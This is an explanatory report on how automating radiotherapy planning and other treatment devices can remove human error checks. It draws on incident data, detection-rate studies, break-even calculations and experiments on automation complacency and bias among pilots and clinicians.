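# Human oversight and staffing of automated medical devices

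## What do automated treatment devices do, and how can automation remove a check?

An automated treatment device is a medical device that carries out some or all of the steps of setting up, adjusting and delivering a treatment. Examples include radiotherapy machines, dialysis machines, insulin pumps and hospital drug pumps. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a person formerly carried out, and this definition fits these devices well. The nurses, physicists and technicians who set up treatments by hand often found mistakes too, and a hospital that automates their steps may keep that protection, lose it or improve on it.

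### An ordinary radiotherapy appointment

Radiotherapy uses radiation to kill tumour cells, usually in daily sessions over several weeks. Radiation therapists (called therapeutic radiographers in the UK) position the patient and operate the machine, but most of the work happens elsewhere before the first session. According to *General Aspects of Identification, Prevention, and Protection From Medical Errors*, a standard course may involve more than 300 steps and interactions between staff, equipment and planning software.

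*Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* describes a fairly typical department, though hospitals differ in the details. Therapists first scan the patient in the treatment position and photograph the set-up for their colleagues. A radiation oncologist, the physician in charge, outlines the tumour on the scan. A dosimetrist, a specialist in treatment planning, then chooses beams that give the tumour its dose and spare the organs around it. The oncologist reviews and approves this plan, and a medical physicist checks it again and signs it. The software blocks treatment if either approval is missing. On the day of treatment, the therapists confirm the patient's identity, position the patient, compare a new image with the planning scan, leave the room and watch the delivery on monitors.

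The physicist's review is a formal check, meaning a step added to the procedure to find errors. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine wants it finished before the first session. The checks in its *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* include confirming that the dose per session and the total dose in the prescription match the plan. *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT* counts 151 items in the association's full list for this review. Physicists review the chart again each week and at the end of the course, and *AAPM task group report 275.S* classes all these reviews as safety barriers. A safety barrier is any human or technical defence that prevents, catches or contains an error, so the software lock on unapproved plans is also one. A barrier's detection rate is the share of the errors reaching it that it finds.

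Timing affects whether a formal check can change a patient's care. The department in *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* used to hold weekly case reviews, which rarely changed care because treatment had already begun. It moved to daily review of outlines and prescriptions before planning, and 28% of cases then needed some modification.

People catch other errors through incidental checks, when they notice a mistake in the course of doing the work. The table compares the two kinds of check for the appointment above. The last column gives examples of incidental checks, since no job description lists them.

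| Person | Asked to catch | May notice while working |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncologist | A plan that misses the tumour or overdoses a healthy organ | A change in the patient's illness since the scan |
| Dosimetrist | Little beyond slips in the dosimetrist's own plan | A gap in an outline, or a dose unusual for that tumour |
| Medical physicist | A mismatch between prescription and plan, or a wrong dose calculation | The same odd result from the software in several patients |
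| Radiation therapists | The wrong patient, body site or position | Weight loss, a loose mask, a patient who looks different from yesterday |

Incidental checks probably matter most on unusual days. *Prevention of gross setup errors in radiotherapy* reports that set-up accidents at one clinic typically occurred in unexpected circumstances, when staff may bypass safeguards designed for routine treatment. For example, if a tumour lies far to one side, the imaging arm would hit the couch or the patient, so therapists take the image with the couch a few centimetres off and correct the position by hand. In another of the clinic's examples, therapists shift a patient's support device along the couch to keep metal out of the beam, and a substitute who isn't told sets the patient up in the wrong place, an error that a therapist who treated the patient the day before might notice.

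That therapist also has information that isn't in the chart. If the planning scan belongs to another patient, the outline, the plan and the dose calculation can be consistent with one another and still all be wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several checks fail at once, for instance because they all rely on the same data.

### Levels of automation

The engineer Thomas Sheridan graded automation on a ten-level scale, which *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* applies to medicine. At level 1 the person has full control. At level 5 the machine carries out its recommendation if the person approves, at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time, and at level 10 it acts without informing anyone. Treatment devices can be sorted into four broad groups, in which the machine advises, acts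 after approval, acts unless someone stops it, or acts alone.

A smart infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, checks the dose a nurse enters against a stored range for that drug and warns the nurse if the dose is outside it. The nurse can then correct the dose or, for many of the limits, confirm it as entered.

Ethos, a radiotherapy machine made by Varian, delivers treatment after a person approves the plan. It performs online adaptive radiotherapy, in which software recomputes the plan from a new scan while the patient lies on the treatment table. According to *Automated planning architectures for online adaptive radiotherapy*, imaging, outlining, plan optimisation, dose verification and quality assurance must all happen in that time. At the clinic described in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, the oncologist reviews the outlines that Ethos proposes and chooses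 a plan, and a physicist recalculates the dose with separate software before anyone loads the plan for treatment.

Lasers that correct eyesight carry out a programmed sequence unless stopped. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, then supervises while the lasers cut the flap and reshape the cornea. *Surgery 4.0* places these lasers at level 4 of a six-level surgical scale, along with bone-milling robots and brain radiosurgery. An ordinary radiotherapy beam works in much the same way once the therapist switches it on.

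An automated insulin delivery system is a closed-loop device, meaning that it measures the patient's state and adjusts the treatment without a person approving each change. It reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and raises or lowers the insulin flow, even while the wearer sleeps. Most wearers still enter their meals.

A single device can have several levels of automation at once, because each function has its own level. The international technical report on medical electrical equipment summarised in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* therefore classifies devices separately by who generates an option, who selects it, who executes it and who monitors the result. Ethos generates the plans and executes one of them, while people select the plan and monitor the result. A drug pump's level changes when a hospital links it to the electronic record, because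 the order can then fill in the pump's settings and the nurse only confirms them. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have made that link, although it further reduces medication errors. Because the nurse no longer types in the settings, the link removes a chance to mistype them, but also a chance to notice that a number looks wrong.

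Automation can also add a check that no person performed. *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions* describes two powered surgical staplers. One fires whenever the surgeon activates it. The other first measures the tissue between its jaws and does not fire if the tissue is too thick or too thin.

### Three ways to lose a check

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A check can disappear when automation replaces the human activity that included it or when automation changes that activity, and the second is harder to see.

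When automation removes a step, it sometimes also removes the person who performed it. The Ethos clinic examined a hypothetical workflow in which an oncologist and a physicist attend only the patient's first session, and two therapists run the later ones and can call for help. The procedure can reassign the formal checks to the therapists. But the whole team at that clinic usually watches the outlining and the plan review, whoever is responsible for them, so the new workflow would also remove two observers whose watching isn't listed as anyone's task.

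In other cases the person stays but checks less carefully. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its possible failures require, and so missing failures or noticing them late. This can happen when a therapist's attention drifts during the two-hundredth uneventful delivery. Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. An oncologist shows this bias by accepting a proposed outline without comparing it with the scan. Experiments have produced both effects in experts as well as novices. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013 after its pilots relied on an automatic throttle to hold their speed and did not realise that they had misconfigured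 it.

Automation can also remove a check when a person still looks but can no longer judge what they see. One cause is skill fade, the loss of a learned skill through lack of practice. Another is the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty of taking over from a machine without having followed what it was doing. A hospital can also create the same situation immediately by assigning a check to someone who never had the skill.

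In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), Nealon, Douglas and colleagues planted errors in the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that outlines and plans treatments automatically. They told participants that they were testing usability and did not mention that the cases might contain errors. Four trainee oncologists caught 75% of the errors in the prescription forms. After the team rearranged the form, five new trainees caught all of them. Physicists were responsible for approving the outlines, and the first ones tested found half the errors. The team then restarted the test because of a software bug, with one error left in the set, an outline with missing slices. Every physicist missed it. The physicists still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5, and said it was no higher because they were not used to being responsible for outlines.

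With only four physicists, the result is only suggestive, and lack of skill may not fully explain it. Anyone scrolling through the images could have seen the gap, and the physicists also complained about the length of the report, so they may have skimmed it. A shorter report helps a reviewer who skims but does little for one who cannot tell a good outline from a bad one. Distraction also led one radiation therapist in the study to approve all the scans after naming every error aloud.

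### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of these problems, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), predates most of the devices. It is about process plants and cockpits.

1. Designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which few people have planned any support. The designer's own errors stay in the system as well.
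2. Two duties remain: to monitor the machine, and to take over or call someone when it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, and manual skill deteriorates without use. A once experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is wrong, so it demands more skill than normal running does.
4. It also requires knowledge of the process. People retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and they acquire this kind only through practice with feedback. The first operators of an automated plant live off what they learned under manual control, and their successors will not have it.
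5. It requires a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must act at once has only minimal information.
6. Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance experiments show that even a motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms must therefore do the watching, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without taking them in.
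7. The plant installed the machine because it decides faster and better than the operator, using more information. The operator therefore cannot verify its decisions in real time, and can only ask whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is a poor standard for accepting them.

Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone actively controlling the system could do. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

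The paper supports some of these premises with experiments and others with observation and reasoning, and some apply to treatment devices more than others. Bainbridge accepts that where stopping is simple and has few drawbacks, the machine should just shut itself down. A radiotherapy beam can usually stop mid-session, which delays the treatment, so the premises about sudden takeover matter less there than for a machine that keeps an anaesthetised patient stable. The premises about monitoring matter more, because a beam that follows a wrong plan looks like any other beam. The physicist at the Ethos clinic verifies the machine's decisions with the help of a second program that recalculates the dose. This overcomes the limits of human speed, but it cannot reveal that the oncologist approved the wrong outline.

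Her paper also explains that incidental checks happen because operators in manual control notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at to do the job. But these operators may be as poor as anyone at noticing changes in other variables.

### Why hospitals automate

Staff shortages are one reason to automate treatment planning. In Cardenas, Harms and Wang (2026), *Parallel/Opposed*, a published debate on automated planning, Carlos Cardenas cites a national survey that found 10.7% of radiation therapy posts and 11.4% of dosimetry posts vacant. Another reason is the cost of staff time. In one trial with 30 head and neck patients, automated planning roughly halved the 64 minutes of active work per plan, and clinicians who did not know which plan was which chose the automated one for 29 of the 30. Automation can also make plans more consistent. When seven planners each planned the same 15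 prostate cases, software assistance cut the spread in plan quality by about half. Automation could also widen access. Nealon and colleagues' planning software is meant for clinics in poorer countries, where, according to *The increasing role of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, the lack of specialists affects millions of patients. The same article argues that widespread adaptive treatment is possible only with automation, because otherwise patients would lie on the table too long.

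Both debaters want a clinician to approve every plan, but they disagree about how clinicians stay able to judge the plans. Cardenas would have software produce most plans without routine adjustment and reserve human effort for exceptions and final approval. Joseph Harms replies that supervisors learn how a planning system fails by working with it. He cites a breast cancer study in which 74% of automated plans met their dose goals without manual changes and 86% did after small ones. Cardenas takes the same figures as evidence that most plans needed no manual work. *Global spotlight editorial* (2026) largely agrees with him. It expects expertise to shift from making plans to supervising the systems that make them, but grants that some practical abilities may fade if staff use those systems passively.

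## How many errors do staff catch, and how much must a machine improve to replace them?

When a hospital removes a staff check, the machine must prevent enough additional errors to make up for those the check would have caught. That number depends on the check's detection rate, which hospitals rarely know. Evidence about the rate comes from reports of errors that somebody noticed and from experiments in which researchers planted errors for staff to find.

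### What UK hospitals report

UK radiotherapy departments voluntarily report errors and near misses to a national system. *Biennial radiotherapy event data analysis and learning report* (UK Health Security Agency [UKHSA], 2026) covers 25,831 events from 2024 and 2025, about 6.4 for every 1,000 attendances. They ranged from badly communicated appointments to treatment in the wrong position, and 97% had little or no effect on the patient.

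For most events, the agency identified the step that revealed the problem (the effective barrier) and any safety barrier that should have stopped it but did not (an ineffective barrier). Approval of the images that therapists take at the machine was the most common single barrier of both kinds, making up 31.0% of the effective barriers and 12.2% of the ineffective ones. End-of-process checks, which staff carry out when they finish a stage such as planning or data entry, made up 41.2% of the ineffective barriers.

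The table shows how many events some of the main barriers revealed and how many they missed. The last column divides the number revealed by the total of revealed and missed events.

| Safety barrier | Events revealed | Events missed | Share revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of images taken at the machine | 3,149 | 1,122 | 74% |
| Review of notes during the course of treatment | 1,066 | 289 | 79% |
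| End-of-process checks at treatment | 847 | 1,022 | 45% |
| End-of-process checks after planning | 507 | 925 | 35% |
| End-of-process checks after data entry | 488 | 1,015 | 32% |
| End-of-process checks at the planning scan | 231 | 827 | 22% |

The last column covers only errors that someone noticed and reported, so it isn't a detection rate. If staff miss an error at the end of planning, one of several later steps may expose it, and the miss then enters the database. Few steps remain after staff check the images at the machine, so an error they miss there may never be discovered. Late checks can therefore look better than early ones even when staff are equally good at both. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a planner who spots a slip and corrects it within a minute may not file a report.

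Staff also detect some events too late to prevent them, because they review some images only after the session, when the patient has already received the radiation. Image approval revealed 37% of the serious incidents that UK inspectorates passed to the agency, more than any other step.

Reporting habits also differ between providers. One provider sent 12 reports in two years and another sent 2,242. In a 2024 survey, fewer than half of providers reported events at every level of severity. Reports per 1,000 attendances therefore don't measure the error rate, and a department with many reports may simply be more open than its neighbours.

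The same caution applies to trends. Between 2021 and 2025, equipment or IT failure rose from 10.3% to 17.0% of the contributory factors that staff recorded, while slips and lapses fell from 31.2% to 26.7%. This could mean that machines are failing more often, that people are making fewer mistakes, or that departments are reporting faults more readily. Near misses also fell from 26.3% to 22.9% of reports, while minor incidents rose. Many of the equipment events are repeat scans after a fault, which give the patient a small extra dose. An increase in these scans could produce that shift even if every barrier worked as well as before.

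The UK data also contain some evidence about incidental checks. UKHSA counts a step as a safety barrier only if someone deliberately added it to the core work of planning and delivering treatment. Such barriers revealed 10,144 of the 23,884 events with a known method of detection, or 42%. The other 58% were found during ordinary work. Nearly two-fifths of these were found while staff were taking images or dealing with something unexpected, and equipment faults are common at both steps. A machine that breaks down is easy to notice, so these cases provide little evidence about vigilance. But staff also found 777 events while positioning patients, and positioning was one of the main ways they caught errors before treatment. A device that positioned patients by itself would have to find those errors another way.

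A department can estimate its true detection rate more accurately by making the same check twice. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* describes a clinic that records whether physicists find an error at their initial review or at the first weekly review. Suppose both reviews find the same share of the errors that reach them. If the initial review finds 60 errors and the weekly review finds 24 more, the second number is 40% of the first, so each review misses 40% of errors and finds 60%. The plans then contained about 100 errors, and 16 escaped both reviews. This estimate leaves out any error that neither review could find.

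### How well staff review treatment plans

In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012) studied 4,407 incidents that staff at two academic clinics logged between 2007 and 2010. None had harmed a patient, but 292 could have been severe. The team asked which of 15 common checks could have detected each of those 292 incidents and each of 30 minor ones. On average, four of the checks could have detected a potentially severe incident.

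The physicist's review of the plan before treatment could have caught 63% of the incidents, and no other single check could have caught more than half. Seven checks together could have caught 97%, and adding more did not help. The best combination included the oncologist's plan review, the weekly chart check, dose measurement during treatment and a pause in which the therapists confirm the details. The test measurements that clinics commonly make before delivering complex plans added little.

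These figures describe the errors a check could have caught if the person doing it had looked in the right place and recognised the problem, not the errors anyone did catch. Some later publications drop this distinction. Cancer Care Ontario (2020), the Canadian province's cancer agency, cites this study for a plan review "detection rate" of more than 60%. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) states that plan review detects 63% of errors and that the combined checks detected 97% before they affected patients.

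Physicists caught much less in practice. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, studied 356 potentially serious near misses from one clinic's records, all of which began before the plan review. The review could have detected 180 of them. Of those, 125 went through the review, and the physicists caught 47, or 38%. A detection rate should also include errors that reach a check but that the check cannot detect. There were up to 176 of these, and if all of them reached the review, the physicists caught only 16% of the errors that reached it.

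The share of incidents that plan review could catch also depends on which incidents a study includes. It was 51% at this clinic, but 81% for 81 events that Gopan and colleagues took from an international database. Incident records may also understate how well reviewers perform, since physicists may fix an easy error without logging it.

Researchers can avoid that problem by planting the errors themselves. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, gave eight physicists a set of six mock charts. The charts contained 17 errors, which the team chose because similar ones had been frequent and severe in real incident records. The physicists caught 67% of them (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%). They caught 92% of mismatches between the planned and prescribed dose, but only 38% of cases where the planning system had the wrong centre point for the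 beams. No one caught the use of a wrong CT scan, but few reviews included that error, so the true detection rate could be as high as 39%.

This test probably overstates how many errors physicists catch. Each mock chart contained several errors, whereas AAPM (2024), the physicists' association, notes that in routine work a physicist may check several plans before finding a significant problem. In daily practice, physicists therefore probably catch between 38% and 67% of the errors that a plan review can detect.

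Physicists seem to do about as well when software has produced the plan. In the checklist study, eight physicists caught 27 of 40 errors planted in automated plans, or 68%. Two weeks later they caught 35 of 40 in a new set with a checklist, though by then they also had more practice. As in the 2018 test, some errors were much harder to see than others. Without the checklist, the physicists caught only a quarter of the plans in which the software had scaled the dose wrongly.

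Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested whether physicists catch two mistakes that users can still make when software does all the outlining and planning. A user may enter the wrong dose or the wrong margin, which is the rim of tissue around the target that the beam also covers in case the target moves. Five physicists reviewed 20 automated prostate plans, five of which contained such mistakes. By the study's own count, they caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct one.

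The physicists did much worse at checking the margins. Two did not comment on them at all and missed every error. The other three caught every wrong margin but also objected to many correct ones, and one of them accepted only 13% of the correct cases. When a reviewer objects to nearly every plan, colleagues cannot tell which plans are wrong. The errors mattered because the narrow margins left the edge of the intended area short of its minimum dose.

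All five physicists came from one institution. They did not see the form where the user had entered the margins, so the test represents a clinic where the reviewer looks only at the finished plan. A wrong entry might be easier to find in a clinic where reviewers compare the plan with the original request.

Other professions miss errors too. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which doctors missed 45% of the planted errors at chart rounds, meetings where they review one another's plans. Five therapists did better in the hazard test by Nealon and colleagues, catching an average of 87% of the errors planted in planning scans. The gap may reflect differences between the tasks as well as the people, since a fault in a scan can be easier to see than a fault in a plan.

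Many hospitals ask two people to make the same check. *Enhancing patient safety in radiotherapy* (Lastrucci, Esposito and colleagues, 2024) describes an Italian department where one therapist completes a 16-item checklist the day before a patient's first treatment and a second therapist verifies it. Over six months, 32 of the 285 completed checklists (11%) contained at least one error. Most of the errors were missing signatures or images.

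That 11% depends on both how many errors the charts contained and how well the therapists found them, so a department with careless planners and poor checkers could report the same figure as one with careful planners and excellent checkers. The study also does not report how many errors the second therapist found after the first had finished, which is the number a hospital would need most if it wanted to go from two checkers to one.

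### The break-even calculation

If a department knows its detection rates, it can calculate how much a machine must improve on people. Suppose that *p* errors enter a pathway with three checks, whose detection rates are *d*1, *d*2 and *d*3. Each check lets through the share that it does not detect. The number of errors that reach the patient is then

*p* × (1 − *d*1) × (1 − *d*2) × (1 − *d*3).

In a hypothetical department, the plan review detects 63% of errors and two weaker checks detect 40% each. The 63% is generous because it is Ford and colleagues' figure for what a review could catch. Of every 1,000 errors, the plan review leaves 370 undetected, the next check leaves 222 and the last leaves 133, so 13.3% of errors reach patients.

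Now the department automates the work and drops the two weaker checks. The table shows what happens if the machine makes as many errors as people did, and how much it must reduce that number so that no more errors go uncaught than before.

| Checks in place | Errors reaching patients, per 1,000 | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| All three (63%, 40%, 40%) | 133 | None |
| Plan review only, at 63% | 370 | 2.8-fold |
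| Plan review only, at 40% | 600 | 4.5-fold |

The last row covers the possibility that the remaining reviewer becomes less attentive because the machine is usually right. The machine must then make no more than 222 errors for every 1,000 that people made.

As long as the plan review stays equally good, it reduces errors by the same proportion before and after automation, so the 2.8-fold figure depends only on how many errors the removed checks catch. The required reduction is 1 ÷ [(1 − *d*2) × (1 − *d*3)]. It would be 1.2-fold if each of the two removed checks caught 10% of errors, 6.3-fold if each caught 60%, and 25-fold if each caught 80%. Most of the research has measured the plan review, which departments usually keep, so the detection rates of the removed checks are the least certain.

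A good enough machine can still let far fewer errors reach patients, even with fewer checks. If it cut errors tenfold and only the plan review remained, 37 errors would reach patients, compared with 133 when people did the work and all three checks were in place. If the reviewer's detection rate also fell to 40%, 60 errors would reach patients, which is still less than half the original number.

However, the 2.8-fold reduction has to apply to all the errors in the pathway, which means eliminating 64% of them. *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* (Huq, Fraass and colleagues, 2016) cites several analyses in which flaws in the overall process caused far more radiotherapy events than equipment faults or calculation errors. A machine that calculates perfectly but accepts whatever margin a user types in may therefore leave most of the errors in place. One that also takes over the transfer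 of information between staff could remove many more.

The benefit also depends on which errors the machine prevents. Physicists in the 2018 test caught 92% of the plans whose dose did not match the prescription. At that rate, a machine that prevented 1,000 such mismatches would spare only 80 patients, because the plan review would have caught the rest. A machine that prevented 100 plans made on the wrong scan would spare 100 patients, if reviewers do miss all of these. A department should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of error.

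It should also weight each kind of error by the harm it does, since the formula counts a wrong dose and a missing signature equally. The formula leaves out the benefit of finding an error after the first session, which can be substantial in radiotherapy. Serious UK events that affected the delivery of treatment commonly affected one session of a course, and staff could correct for them in the remaining sessions.

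### Errors that every check misses

Multiplying the detection rates assumes that the checks fail independently, meaning that an error that gets past one check is no harder for the next to find. A common-cause failure, such as a planning scan that belongs to another patient, breaks this assumption.

Suppose that 10% of errors are invisible to all three checks in the hypothetical department. Of every 1,000 errors, these 100 always reach patients. The checks work as before on the other 900 and let through 13.3% of them, or 120. In total, 220 errors (22%) reach patients, instead of 13.3%. (If 63%, 40% and 40% are averages over all errors, including the invisible ones, then the checks must catch a larger share of the visible ones, and the total is 18%.) More checks of the same kind cannot bring the total below 10%.

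Nobody knows what share of errors escapes every check. In the study by Ford and colleagues, about 3% of incidents escaped the best combination of checks. The real share may well be higher, because errors that no check can detect are the least likely to appear in an incident log. UKHSA questions the independence of the late checks in which UK staff look for errors that have already occurred, and warns that these checks are vulnerable to cognitive bias. For instance, a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved a plan may expect it to be right.

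Common-cause failure reduces how much a machine must improve to replace some checks, because those checks could not have caught the invisible errors anyway. If 10% of errors are invisible, dropping the two weaker checks raises the number that reach patients from 220 to 433 per 1,000. The machine then needs a 2.0-fold improvement to break even, compared with 2.8-fold when no errors are invisible. If the remaining review's catch rate for visible errors also falls to 40%, the required improvement is 2.9-fold instead of 4.5-fold.

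It also makes a check that uses different information more valuable. Suppose that a therapist who has met the patient notices half of the errors that are invisible to the three formal checks, and no other errors. The therapist finds only 5% of all errors, but the number reaching patients falls from 220 to 170 per 1,000. A fourth formal check that detected 40% of the visible errors would reduce it to 172. A department that ranked its checks by detection rate would put the therapist last and might remove that check before any of the others.

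## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

The break-even calculation depends heavily on whether the remaining reviewer stays attentive. Psychologists have studied for decades whether reliable machines make people check less. Their early experiments used flight simulators, and more recent ones have tested clinicians who use software to help them read medical images.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

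Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Forty volunteers spent four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine for malfunctions, and they had to step in whenever the routine missed one.

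The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some volunteers, either 56% or 87.5%, and alternated between these levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the groups' detection rates diverged. Volunteers caught 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. The constant group included people whose routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so people may relax with a machine that behaves predictably even if it isn't very good.

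When monitoring was their only task, volunteers detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. A radiation therapist who only watches the beam is therefore more likely to catch a failure than one who is also preparing for the next patient. A department that cuts its staff may leave the remaining therapist with both jobs.

People don't always check less when a machine is usually right. In 1989 the FAA published a simulation study of air traffic monitoring in which a computer flagged possible conflicts between aircraft but occasionally missed one. The researchers expected people using the computer to catch fewer of the missed conflicts than people working without it, but the results did not support this. This may be because the volunteers did not also have to steer an aircraft by hand.

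*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people detected more failures as the automation became less reliable. But even with the least reliable version, they did worse than people who monitored the system without automation.

### How attention moves away from the machine

The standard explanation comes from a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argue that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An aircraft drifts within seconds if the pilot neglects the steering, but usually nothing happens if the pilot neglects an automated gauge monitor. Each uneventful hour seems to confirm that the monitor needs little supervision, so the pilot checks it even less.

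Eye-tracking studies support this account. According to Merritt and colleagues, operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But complacency persisted when two research teams moved the monitoring display to the centre of the screen, so people can apparently have a display in plain view and still not take in what it shows.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They said that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. If that is right, a hospital gains little by reminding therapists to stay alert. The experiments on teams, however, are slightly more encouraging about training.

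### Missed faults and wrong advice

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick separated the two forms of automation bias. People make omission errors when they miss something the machine did not flag, and commission errors when they follow its wrong advice. Students flew a simulated aircraft, some with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always accurate.

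When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time. So a mostly helpful aid made people worse, at least when it failed, at a task they could do almost perfectly without it.

In a later experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues tested whether a second crew member helps. Pairs missed unannounced events (omission errors) as often as people working alone, and were just as likely to follow wrong advice (commission errors). Training about automation bias partly helped, reducing commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible explanation is that advice gives people something specific to verify, while a silent machine gives them no cue to start looking.

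The result for pairs also matters for double checks, because a second reviewer who trusts the same machine may miss the same errors as the first. The second student in each pair may have added almost nothing, but the students were not professionals, and they watched the same events together. Two nurses who each work out a dose separately are more likely to catch different mistakes.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

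*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known clinical experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. With each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

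*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) examined a similar question. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The table compares the readers by experience. Its last two columns cover scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Brain scans rated clear, AI wrong |
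|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, and the most experienced readers in the aneurysm study were not swayed. However, each group in that study gave only 30 ratings of these scans. The mammography figures probably exaggerate the harm because they compare wrong advice with correct advice instead of with no advice, so some of the fall comes from losing correct help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they use a real tool.

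A mammography study from July 2026 links the effect to attention. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on these images less often and for less time. Missing these cancers is an omission error, and it resembles what happened in the flight simulators.

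Wrong advice can do harm even when the software is useful overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of radiography, correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. At those rates, feedback that was right more than about 26% of the time would improve average accuracy. Among students, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 9.6, so the feedback would have to be right more than about 42% of the time.

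*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested a working AI system with 28 pathology professionals. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on screen. To add time pressure, the researchers allowed only ten seconds per image for half the images. The AI's mistakes were real, unlike those in the mammography study, which the researchers invented. The software was trained on one set of images and tested partly on others, and it was highly accurate on about half of them.

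The AI reduced the average error in people's estimates of the percentage of tumour cells from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But some tests of tumour DNA need at least 25% tumour cells, so the team also counted how often the AI changed whether people placed a sample on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), someone who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, the AI corrected a mistake. The AI therefore improved estimates on average without improving decisions based on the threshold, although the difference between 38 and 29 could be due to chance.

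There were 19 of these reversals with the time limit and 19 without it, but those made under time pressure were more serious, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. People also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they had to hurry.

The 7% figure is hard to compare with a detection rate because it is the number of reversals divided by all assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the person was wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among assessments where the person started out right and the AI was wrong. But nobody made the second estimate without AI, so a few of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway.

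In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) found much better resistance to bad advice. In a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. They then saw a dose supposedly recommended by AI. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, such as a large increase in the drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

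The researchers also asked the doctors whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses. They rarely changed their decision about an unsafe dose when the nurse argued against it.

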